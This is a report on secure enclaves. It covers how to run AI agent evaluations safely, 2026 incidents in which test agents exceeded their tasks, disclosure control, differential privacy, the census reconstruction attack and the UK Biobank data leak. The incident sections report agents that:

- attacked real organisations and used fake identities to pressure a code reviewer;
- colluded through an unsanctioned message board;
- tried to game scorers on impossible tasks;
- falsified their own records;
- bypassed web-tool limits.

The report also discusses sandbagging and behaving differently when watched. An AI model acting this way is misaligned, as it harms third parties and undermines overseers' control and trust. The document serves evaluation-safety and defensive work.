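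## Testing models that can act on their surroundings

An enclave that hosts a test of an AI agent has to stop people from taking secrets out, as any data enclave does, and also stop the agent from acting outside the enclave. During a test, the agent chooses its own next step, writes and runs code, installs software and may work for hours without anyone approving each action. It can also send messages and log in to other computers. In an enclave that holds patient records or census files, the operator has to control the researchers and the code they bring, but the data can't act on its own.

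In 2026 three organisations reported that AI agents had gone beyond their tasks and acted on real people, companies or websites. The most serious incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises, in which an agent tries to break into a practice system and retrieve a protected piece of data. None of the reported incidents came from a biological test.

### The incidents of 2026

On 28 July the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The institute was running a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs. It had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went outside the exercise in 10 runs and took 19 actions aimed at real people and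 organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes to it. The reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had been going on since 25 July because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

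AISI had given the agents the internet connection, so they didn't have to break out of their sandbox (an isolated computing environment). In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within its limits, but other agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. With earlier models, it hadn't been clear that such an instruction was necessary.

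The OpenAI incident, also in July, was much larger. Agents working on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

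Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. It also found that agents had falsified their own records, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts, METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

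Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was discovered only in August, while staff were collecting transcripts for METR.

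A further report in October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered milder behaviour, some of it during the company's internal use of Claude. According to the report, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

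### What the incidents mean for biological tests

Severe incidents may be less common in biological tests. Hacking exercises reward agents for getting around obstacles, so they are more likely than most tests to produce this behaviour. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. AISI already had detailed network controls on all its other evaluations, so its biological tests should not have had the same open connection.

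But several of the conditions behind the incidents could also occur in a biological agent test. The tasks are hard, some may be faulty, and the agent works for a long time with some of its safeguards off. The consequences could be worse. One AISI agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. In a biological test, an agent looking for help in this way could publish a secret question or a hazardous answer.

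Rare behaviour is likely to appear eventually if an agent is run enough times. If an agent goes outside its task in one run out of a thousand, the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Runs are not always independent, however. In the AISI incident, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

A biological evaluator needs to turn off a model's biological filters to measure its biological knowledge, but it can usually leave the cyber filters on, a precaution AISI's cyber team could not take. This would interfere little with the evaluation, provided the evaluator checks that the cyber filters don't block ordinary scientific programming.

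### What changed afterwards

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs its tests. It had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, which AISI says is not finished. Staff now have to justify open internet access, which is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

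Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, which it set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator confirms before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed, has the model try to escape from it under close supervision, and checks that each task can be solved. In prompts, the evaluator should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that there is no connection. A monitor reads the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and ends it if the model goes out of scope.

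These rules apply to cyber evaluations, but most would suit evaluations of AI agents in biology equally well. Anthropic and OpenAI had also slowed or paused some of their own work by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In October, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

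Anthropic's rules leave a gap for an evaluator with secret questions, because the one permitted connection sends every question to the developer unless the model also runs inside the enclave. Live monitoring is also awkward in a double-blind evaluation, because the monitor has to read everything and alert a person when something goes wrong. Developer staff who respond to the alert may see the questions, and evaluator staff who respond may see reasoning that the developer wanted to keep private.

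The two sides could run the monitor inside the hardware enclave and let it send out only a notice that it had stopped the run. They would have to agree in advance who may open the record afterwards. This problem did not arise in the double-blind pilots of 2024 and 2026, because the models in them only responded to prompts.

### What can be copied into the enclave

An offline test is safer, but an agent without its usual tools may look less capable than it is. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that in an early AISI test, an Anthropic model with bioinformatics software matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. A test without the software would have missed this ability.

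AISI opened the internet connection so that its agents could fetch tools. An enclave's staff can remove that need by installing the tools beforehand, but other things an AI agent might look for online during a biological task are harder to replace.

| What the agent needs | Can it go inside? | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Partly: many open-access papers come as bulk downloads, but subscription journals need a licence | Papers behind paywalls, and anything newer than the copy |
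| Public databases of sequences and protein structures | Mostly: the main ones offer full downloads | Recent entries; the largest copies also need a lot of storage |
| Open-source software and open biological design models | Yes, along with the other software they depend on | Little, if staff confirm that everything works offline |
| Commercial and web-only design tools | Only if the supplier provides an offline version | Possibly the best tool for the task |
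| Web search, forums and help pages | Only a saved selection | The chance to find an unexpected source or fix an unfamiliar error |
| Laboratories and DNA suppliers | Only as a simulation | Evidence that a design works, and the checks a real customer would face |

Nearly all these losses lower the score, so the main danger is a false negative. The size of the drop depends on the task. The ReproBAIT agents did well offline on several computational tasks, but scores would fall more on a task that requires the agent to find scattered laboratory advice.

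Evaluators could estimate how much performance agents lose offline by giving them harmless tasks that need similar skills to the hazardous ones, once with internet access and once without. If the scores are close, evaluators can run the hazardous tasks offline with more confidence. If the scores differ widely, evaluators should add the missing material or report the offline score as a minimum.

Working offline also has scientific advantages. The agent can't look up a published answer, and a fixed copy of the literature gives every model the same material, so a change in scores is more likely to reflect a change in the models. The copy needs regular updates, however, or the test will gradually become less representative of what a user with an internet connection could do.

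Some evaluators may prefer to let the agent reach only a few approved databases outside the enclave, but for hazardous tasks a complete copy of the databases inside it is better, even if somewhat out of date. In biology, even an ordinary search can reveal test material. To find similar sequences in a public database, the agent has to send its own sequence there, which gives the database's operator part of a question or a hazardous answer even when the agent behaves as it should. The cases Anthropic reported in October also show that a model may work around the limits on its web tool.

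If the copy lacks a database that a task depends on, the task is impossible, and impossible tasks contributed to the incidents at both AISI and OpenAI. Someone should therefore solve each task inside the finished enclave before an agent attempts it. An offline biological enclave would also need an internal store from which agents can install software, and each run needs its own. OpenAI's agents shared a store that did not keep its users apart, and they used it to exchange messages. In a biological enclave, a shared store could let an agent pass hazardous material to other runs.

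### Models that suspect a test

An agent may notice that its surroundings are artificial, however well equipped the enclave is. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Developers and evaluators who want to remain anonymous to each other should expect an agent to find similar clues.

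A model's reasoning also sometimes includes remarks that the model may be in a test, particularly during alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. These remarks don't show how often the same model would suspect that it was in a biological capability test, or whether the suspicion changed its behavior.

If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, the effect depends on the type of test. In a refusal test, it might turn down more requests than it would from an ordinary customer, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. In a capability test, it might deliberately give weak answers. An agent might stay within its limits only because it expects someone to be watching.

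A model can also mistake real systems for part of an exercise, and may then behave more recklessly. Anthropic thinks this may have contributed to the incidents at its outside partner. The models had been told that their environment was simulated, and they may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. AISI could not be certain when the agent in its own incident understood that it was taking real actions.

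High scores are less affected, because a model can't display knowledge it lacks. But it can cheat, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Low scores are more doubtful. The evaluator can check the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. When a decision to relax safeguards depends on a low score, it is worth training a copy of the model on a few correct examples inside the enclave and retesting it, since that brought out the hidden abilities in the sandbagging game.

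## How health and census enclaves check what leaves

An enclave has no internet connection, so data leaves mainly through the airlock. At health and census enclaves, staff use statistical disclosure control to review whatever researchers want to take out. According to the Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), official guidance for British statisticians, a disclosure occurs when someone learns something new about another person or organisation from released data.

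### One table through the airlock

Suppose the economist comparing apprentices with graduates wants to take out a table of average earnings by industry and region. She first has to describe it well enough for someone who doesn't know her work to judge it. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff at British enclaves check such requests. Staff ask which datasets and method the researcher used, how she selected people, what each variable means and why she wants the results released. They also advise researchers to request only the results they need.

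The checker then looks at how many people or companies each figure is based on. The minimum should be at least three, because a total for two can reveal both values. If a table gives the combined turnover of two companies as £1,000,000, a company that knows its own turnover was £400,000 can work out that its rival's was £600,000. Adding a third company to the total prevents this. Data owners set minimums between three and 30, and many enclaves have adopted the ONS minimum of ten. Other kinds of result have similar rules. HBS (2026), which serves researchers using health data in Northern Ireland, requires a correlation to be based on at least ten people and refuses a perfect one, because anyone who knew one of the two values could calculate the other.

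Suppose one cell of the economist's table covers only six apprentices. She could merge two industries or leave the cell blank. If she leaves it blank, she usually has to blank a second cell too. Otherwise a reader could subtract the other cells, 24 and 20, from the total of 50 to find the missing six.

A figure can pass the minimum count and still expose someone who accounts for most of it. This is mainly a problem with business data. Say the economist also wants to publish what employers in one industry spent on apprenticeships. Twelve firms spent £2 million in total, but one spent £1.8 million, so the total nearly reveals that firm's spending. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* lists two common rules for such cases at Ireland's statistics office. Under the (*n*, *k*) rule, a figure is unsafe if the largest *n* contributors make up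 more than *k* per cent of it. Under the *p*% rule, it is unsafe if one contributor could estimate another's share to within *p* per cent. If the second-largest firm spent £100,000, it can subtract that from the total and estimate the largest firm's spending at £1.9 million, which is less than 6% too high.

At the UK's Office for National Statistics, a second checker independently reviews every output, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*. Griffiths and colleagues recommend that the two checkers decide together, and that checkers change partners so that no pair keeps making the same mistake. If the checkers refuse to release an output, they explain why and the researcher can revise it.

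### Fixed rules or judgement

Data professionals disagree about how strictly to apply these limits. In a rules-based system, a table with a cell below the minimum cannot leave the enclave, whereas a principles-based system treats the minimum as a starting point and lets the checker decide whether the result could reveal anything about anyone. According to *Quantitative Data*, a guide to output checking, producers of official statistics mostly use fixed rules, while research enclaves tend to rely on judgement.

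Rules are quick to apply, and every researcher gets the same answer. But they block harmless results. A reader could learn almost nothing about who the patients are from a count of two cases of a rare cancer across the UK, with no further detail. Rules also give false confidence, since a table can meet every minimum and still be unsafe when combined with another. And they don't let checkers weigh the public benefit of a result against its risk. It may be right to publish that one person in a clinical trial had a severe reaction to a drug, even though someone might recognise the patient.

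Judgement takes more time and skill, and it exposes checkers to pressure. Griffiths and colleagues warn that researchers may seek out more lenient checkers, and that tired staff let through outputs they should stop. Even careful people can disagree about what is safe to publish. The Department of Health refused to publish small counts of late abortions because it thought someone might identify the women, but the High Court ruled in 2011 that it should publish the counts.

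An enclave can combine the two by applying the minimum by default and asking the researcher to justify any exception. Checkers can then clear routine tables quickly and have more time for difficult ones.

### The checkers' workload

The ONS service had 868 active projects in July 2026. The UK Data Service, which runs another large British enclave, received five to ten requests every working day in 2019. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) gives the fullest figures. OpenSAFELY, the service for family doctors' records, received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. Monthly requests rose from fewer than ten to more than 40 over that period, and the institute trained over 40 people to check outputs.

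Of 75 checks that reviewers timed, about 55% took less than ten minutes and 95% took less than half an hour. Researchers waited longer because requests queued. OpenSAFELY answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within its seven-day target, though researchers whose output needed changes had to resubmit it. The institute gives the ONS turnaround as five days. At Dundee's health enclave, simple requests take one to three working days, according to HIC's *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE*. These waits are short compared with project approval, but they would matter to an evaluator rushing to finish before a model's release.

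None of these enclaves appears to publish its refusal rate, which would be useful to know because, as Griffiths and colleagues point out, a rate near zero may mean that nobody is checking properly. OpenSAFELY does publish its most common reasons for refusal. Its *Review process for release requests* attributes about 30% of rejections to unrounded counts and about 25% to missing context, both of which researchers could have fixed before submitting their requests.

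### What two safe tables can reveal

The hardest disclosures to catch come from comparing results that are safe on their own, which statisticians call differencing. Suppose an enclave releases the average pay at a firm of 20 people, £31,000. One person leaves, and a later release gives the average for the remaining 19 as £30,000. Both figures meet a minimum group size of ten. But total pay fell from £620,000 to £570,000, so the person who left earned £50,000.

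The two figures may come from different researchers on different projects, or someone outside the enclave may have published one of them. A checker who sees only the second figure has no reason to refuse it, so enclaves need to keep a record of what they have released. Griffiths and colleagues suggest keeping copies of the results themselves.

Nobody can compare every release with every other by hand. OpenSAFELY's 447 requests make almost 100,000 pairs, before counting the separate files in each request. Rounding protects even against comparisons that nobody has thought of. If the enclave had rounded both averages to the nearest thousand, a reader could work out only that the missing person earned between £30,500 and £69,500. But rounding gives less protection as releases accumulate, because each new figure narrows the range.

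### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from all of the releases together. The data holder adds random noise to each result before publishing it. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except for one person's record, and let *M* be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

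Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Epsilon (ε) controls how much one person's record can change the chance of any result. At ε = 0.1, changing somebody's record can make a result at most about 11% more likely, so people can learn very little about that person from the result. A larger ε means less noise, more accurate statistics and a weaker privacy guarantee.

In the pay example, suppose the data holder caps salaries at £100,000 and chooses ε = 1 for each release. A standard method then adds noise averaging £100,000 in size to each payroll total. Someone who subtracts one noisy total from the other gets a useless estimate of the missing salary, typically wrong by £150,000. But the published average for the 20 people is also typically wrong by £5,000. For a group of 20,000, the same noise would shift the average by only about £5. Differential privacy therefore works well only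 for large groups.

The epsilons of separate releases add up. Two releases at ε = 1 have a combined guarantee of ε = 2, which holds even if somebody compares them in a way the data holder never considered. The holder can set a limit on the total and stop publishing when it is reached. The running total serves the same purpose as a checker's memory of past releases, but it measures how much each release could have revealed instead of recording its contents.

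### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau adopted this approach for its 2020 census because it had concluded that its 2010 tables were unsafe. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which can have just one resident. The Bureau had swapped some households' locations before making the tables, but otherwise assumed that combining people into totals would hide individuals.

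In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), most of them current or former Census Bureau staff, tried to reconstruct individual records from the published tables. This was trivial for one block in South Dakota that had a single resident. One table gave his race, another gave his sex and age band, and a third showed that he was not Hispanic. Combining them produced a record that no single table contained. For larger blocks, the researchers treated every published count as an equation and used software to find a list of residents that satisfied all the equations.

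The reconstruction used only 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of residents fitted the published figures, so an attacker could be certain that the rebuilt records matched the Bureau's file, apart from exact ages. Across the whole country, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched the confidential census responses on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, and 46.6% matched when exact age was used instead of age band.

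The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers matched them to lists of names, addresses, ages and sexes. Using commercial databases from around 2010, they attached the correct race and ethnicity to 23.9% of the people listed. Using a more accurate list from the census itself, they did so for 75.5%.

### What the critics said

Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each attaching different identities to the records. In response, Abowd and colleagues calculated how far two solutions could differ, and found that they could not differ at all in the blocks where those 97 million people lived. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of records could differ, and if ages are grouped into bands, they could differ only in race or ethnicity.

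A stronger objection is that the attack can count a name as confirmed even when the rebuilt records don't show which person is which. In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) imagine a block with ten women aged 22 to 24, all white and non-Hispanic. The attack assigns the ten names at random, and every match counts as confirmed because the women's answers are the same. Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that just 17.4% of Americans are the only person of their sex and age group on their block. Abowd and colleagues put the figure at 44%, apparently because they divide ages more finely, but even then most people share their sex and age group with someone on their block.

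Other researchers had noticed that an attacker could do about as well by assuming everyone belongs to the most common racial and ethnic group on their block. Abowd and colleagues accept this and say the national rates are hard to interpret. They argue that a breach occurs only when the census tables reveal something about a person that an attacker could not have inferred if that person had never answered the census. So they looked separately at people who were the only person of their sex and age band on their block and who differed from most of their neighbours in race or ethnicity. About 3.4 million such people lived in blocks with a single possible solution. The table shows how often each method was right about the people it tried to match when using the more accurate list of names.

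| Method | Everyone | Unusual residents |
|---|---|---|
| Records rebuilt from the tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common group | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess at random in proportion to the block's groups | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The critics were right that the headline rate of 75.5% is weak evidence of harm. But the random matching they describe can't explain the results in the right-hand column, because each person counted there was the only possible match. The tables exposed the people who stood out, whom swapping was supposed to protect.

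It is less clear how much this mattered. Many people's race and ethnicity are not secret, and in 2024 Muralidhar and Ruggles knew of no documented case of anyone identifying a real person from the published census tables. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same method could reveal more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage or a child's adoption. They have sketched how to extend it to family relationships but have not published results. Muralidhar and Ruggles doubt that the extension would work, because the Bureau published fewer detailed tables on relationships.

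### The 2020 method and the ban on noise

Muralidhar and Ruggles recount that the Bureau first tried ε = 4.2 for its 2020 method, then raised it in stages to 39.91 after users complained that the trial data were too inaccurate. The inventors of differential privacy had in mind values of about one or less. The formula caps the factor by which one record could change the chance of a result at e^ε. At 39.91, that cap is more than 200 quadrillion, which guarantees almost no privacy but doesn't show that anyone has been exposed. Muralidhar and Ruggles are wrong to present it as the odds of disclosure.

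The Bureau's own attack is better evidence. When Abowd and colleagues protected the 2010 data with the 2020 method and attacked them again, accuracy for the unusual residents fell from 95% to about 22%, little better than guessing in proportion. Swapping the locations of half of all homes only reduced it to 78%. However, this tests only one kind of attack. Differential privacy was attractive because it would cover attacks nobody had invented yet, but ε is so large here that the Bureau has to rely on testing.

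The noise also produced visible errors. Muralidhar and Ruggles list blocks with children but no adults, and populated blocks that are entirely under water. The Census Bureau advises against relying on figures for single blocks.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise from all the Bureau's statistical products. Under the order, which Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau must prefer coarser categories and withhold figures only as a last resort. By August, Bureau officials had conceded that the ban would stop them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. This is what one would expect from earlier research by Abowd and colleagues, who found that the alternatives they examined either failed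 to protect people or made the figures too poor for drawing voting districts.

### Automating the check

Software can take over some of the routine checking. The best-developed example is SACRO, a British project led by the University of the West of England and described in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* (Smith, Albashir and colleagues, 2023). The researcher writes her analysis as usual but replaces the ordinary command for making a table with SACRO's version, which produces the same table and tests it against limits the enclave has set for that dataset. If a cell is too small, she sees a warning at once and can blank the cell, redesign the table or write a request for an exception. The checker later opens the results in a viewer that highlights the problem cells next to her comments.

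SACRO sorts results by the kind of risk they carry, so it needs only a limited set of tests. For example, it treats a pie chart and a table of counts alike because they reveal the same information. A human checker still decides whether a result can be released. The project consulted the public and drew up eight principles for automated checking, which ONS and OpenSAFELY, among others, have adopted.

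The evidence that SACRO checks outputs as accurately as people do is encouraging but limited. Staff at the Grampian health enclave in Scotland ran it on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker, but their account doesn't include error rates or the number of outputs checked. ONS began a pilot in March 2025. It got the Python version running but then had compatibility problems with the versions for the statistical packages Stata and R, according to DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer*. The UK Data Service planned to finish a similar pilot in October 2026.

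Differencing remains difficult to detect. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022), an earlier account of SACRO, criticises older tools for missing it. To detect it, software needs access to earlier releases as well as the current table, and even then it can't account for what other organisations have published.

### When the output is a trained model

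Researchers increasingly want to take out machine-learning models trained on confidential records, for example to predict which patients will return to hospital. These models can reveal information from the records. Some simple types store training records and compare each new patient with them, so releasing the model releases the data. A decision tree sorts patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. If one group contains a single patient, the tree reveals that patient's outcome, just as a table cell with a count of one would.

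Other models leak information less directly. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to tell from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If all the training records came from people with one disease, correctly guessing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that enclaves' existing rules don't deal adequately with the release of trained models. A checker can read a table of 50 numbers but learns nothing from looking at a file of a million weights. In 2022 GRAIMATTER, a British research project, published draft recommendations for guarding against the extra risks of releasing models from enclaves. The project argued that enclaves lacked mature controls for such models and that their staff could not be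 expected to know every risk.

SACRO's team built on that work and turned much of it into software. The enclave's staff fill in a short file with the model's type and location, and the program attacks the model and reports how much it could extract. Smith and colleagues also adapted the familiar rules for tables into tests for models, such as checking a decision tree for groups with too few people. Enclaves have already used the program on models that researchers wanted to take out.

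For decision trees and related models, the team can predict quite accurately which settings will make a model needlessly revealing. Those settings are only weakly linked to how well the model performs, so a researcher can often choose safer ones with little loss of performance. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) recommends assessing large models before training, so that researchers don't spend weeks on one that the enclave will refuse to release.

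Smith and colleagues had not yet extended these methods to more complex models. They also warn against judging a model by how much it leaks on average, since a model that protects most patients may still expose the few with unusual records, as the census tables did. Many enclaves remain cautious. Dundee warns that AI outputs take longer than its usual one to three days, and ONS does not let model files out at all. Passing a test shows only that the attacks tried did not work, and once a researcher has taken the model away, the enclave cannot recall it when someone invents a better attack.

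## What went wrong at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 volunteers, and has approved more than 20,000 researchers around the world to use the data. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping website offered some of the volunteers' health records for sale. UK Biobank vetted users, approved projects, de-identified records and used a controlled platform, but nobody checked the files that researchers took out.

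The fullest account is UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), published in June. All five committee members already sat on the charity's board or its other committees, and one chaired the committee that approves access. They appointed an outside risk expert, whose comments appear in the report.

### From downloads to a platform

After UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, they downloaded de-identified records to their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure and delete it when the project ended, usually after three years. In 2021 UK Biobank launched a cloud platform for all its researchers, mainly because the volunteers' full genome sequences were too large to send out. The sequences had to stay on the platform, but researchers could still download most of the other data.

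In 2024 UK Biobank decided to move almost all work to the platform. By the end of August, its supplier had marked the original data files in thousands of project workspaces as non-downloadable. Researchers still needed their results for publication, so the platform let them download files they had created themselves. Researchers were told in the rules and compulsory training not to pass off people's records as results, but there was no technical check. The block applied only to the original files, so someone could still export an altered copy of the same records.

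UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes. Under safe outputs, the committee lists the charity's review of researchers' publications, which happens after the data have left and covers only what researchers choose to publish. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* reports that most secure environments for health data check files at an airlock before release, and concludes that UK Biobank lagged behind best practice on outputs. In March, a month before the listings came to light, the privacy campaign group medConfidential had noted in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

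The charity knew about the gap. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it could check outputs, but it left other health records there, including diagnosis codes, without that protection. UK Biobank estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it set out to buy an automated system. That estimate is plausible for a service with so many users, but the charity could have limited downloads to what a smaller team could check, as it now plans to do.

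### The records offered for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer individual people's records.

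UK Biobank replaces names with coded identifiers. Staff could match the identifiers in the sellers' samples to the projects that had received them, which let them trace data from a screenshot. On 25 April a second anonymous researcher reported MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. The table shows what the committee knew about each case by June.

| Case | Where UK Biobank traced the data | Explanation from the institution | What remained unknown |
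|---|---|---|---|
| First listing | A project at the Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a registered colleague's login and exported the data | Whether the seller had records on all 500,000 participants, as advertised |
| Second listing | A screenshot to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital; a dataset to Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | Beijing's lead researcher said the dataset was not the one supplied to their project | Who took the data, and how the screenshot got into the listing |
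| Third listing | A project at Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account and exported the data | Who else, if anyone, received a copy |
| MUMDATA | A screenshot in training materials to Soochow University | None reported | The source of a sample dataset, and how the company used the data |

The tracing is the strongest evidence, because UK Biobank could compare the samples with its own files. The accounts of who took the data come from the lead researchers at the hospitals, who had an interest in blaming someone outside their registered teams. UK Biobank could do little to verify these accounts. It had begun to review the platform's logs back to mid-2024, but the committee warned that the logs might be incomplete.

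The second listing is the hardest to explain. After UK Biobank traced the screenshot to Beijing Chao-Yang, the lead researcher there contacted the seller and obtained details of the dataset, which did not match the data supplied to the Beijing project. UK Biobank examined a copy and traced the dataset to the project in Shanghai. The seller may have had material from both projects, but in June the committee still had no clear explanation for the screenshot. UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, and said it might reconsider once the investigation ended.

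Despite this, the committee believes that the people responsible for each of the three listings altered records on the platform and then exported them. Two of the hospitals' accounts support at least part of that, but nobody has explained how records could have been exported in the second case. The listed data may instead have come from older downloads, since many research groups had kept copies from before the 2024 change.

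It is also uncertain how far the records spread. The committee believes that nobody bought the data, but a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained participants' records linked to the third listing, so at least one seller could supply real data. Alibaba removed the listings, but Xianyu sellers deliver files through other channels, so the removal would not have recovered any copies already sent.

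Early official statements reflected some of this confusion. In the Commons on 23 April, the minister Ian Murray said UK Biobank could not be entirely sure about the data involved, according to Hansard's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). He also called the incident "a legitimate download" by an accredited organisation, a phrase a speaker in the Lords later quoted to the government, according to Westminster Brief's *UK Biobank Data*. Murray was right that nobody had hacked the platform. But two of the hospitals later said that unregistered people had used the accounts, and the contract forbade passing the records on.

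### Records posted by accident

Some researchers had already carelessly published UK Biobank participants' records. Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and these researchers uploaded the records along with their code, usually to the code-sharing site GitHub. UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022. A Guardian investigation published on 14 March 2026 brought the problem to public attention.

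The published counts measure different things. The Guardian found that data had appeared online on dozens of occasions, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. Rocher and Morley's April BMJ editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, cites the Guardian for a count of at least 80 legal takedown notices. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, later said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that the data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year".

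One notice can cover several files, and several files can contain the same people, so none of these counts shows how many volunteers the leaks affected. But the 400,000-person file shows that one careless upload can expose data on most of the study's volunteers.

The platform should reduce these accidents, because researchers who hold no records on their own computers can't upload them by mistake. But UK Biobank had already supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects over 12 years. The committee counted about 1,500 institutions that had been allowed to download data before the 2024 change. About 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted their copies, and about 200 had exemptions from the new rule. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running, and the last of them was due to finish a year later.

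The committee says the incident "should no longer be possible" once an output check is in place. This is reasonable for altered tables exported from the platform, if the check works, but the check does not affect data that left years ago.

### The dispute over identifying participants

Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told volunteers that their personal information was safe. The records contain no names, addresses, exact dates of birth or NHS numbers. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, Collins (2026) wrote that after 14 years of sharing data, the charity had no evidence that anyone had identified a participant against their will.

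The Guardian had tested the claim with a volunteer, who gave the newspaper some facts about her health. It matched them to a record in the leaked data. Rocher and Morley say two easily known facts were enough to find the match. Collins did not consider this a failure of confidentiality, because the woman had chosen to share the information and an outsider would need to get similar details from another source.

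Her consent made the test ethical, but the match did not depend on it. Relatives, colleagues or employers may already know the same kind of facts about a person. Rocher and Morley point out that a combination of ordinary details often belongs to only one person in a health dataset. They also cite guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, under which records are personal data if someone could identify people from them using public information and standard investigative methods.

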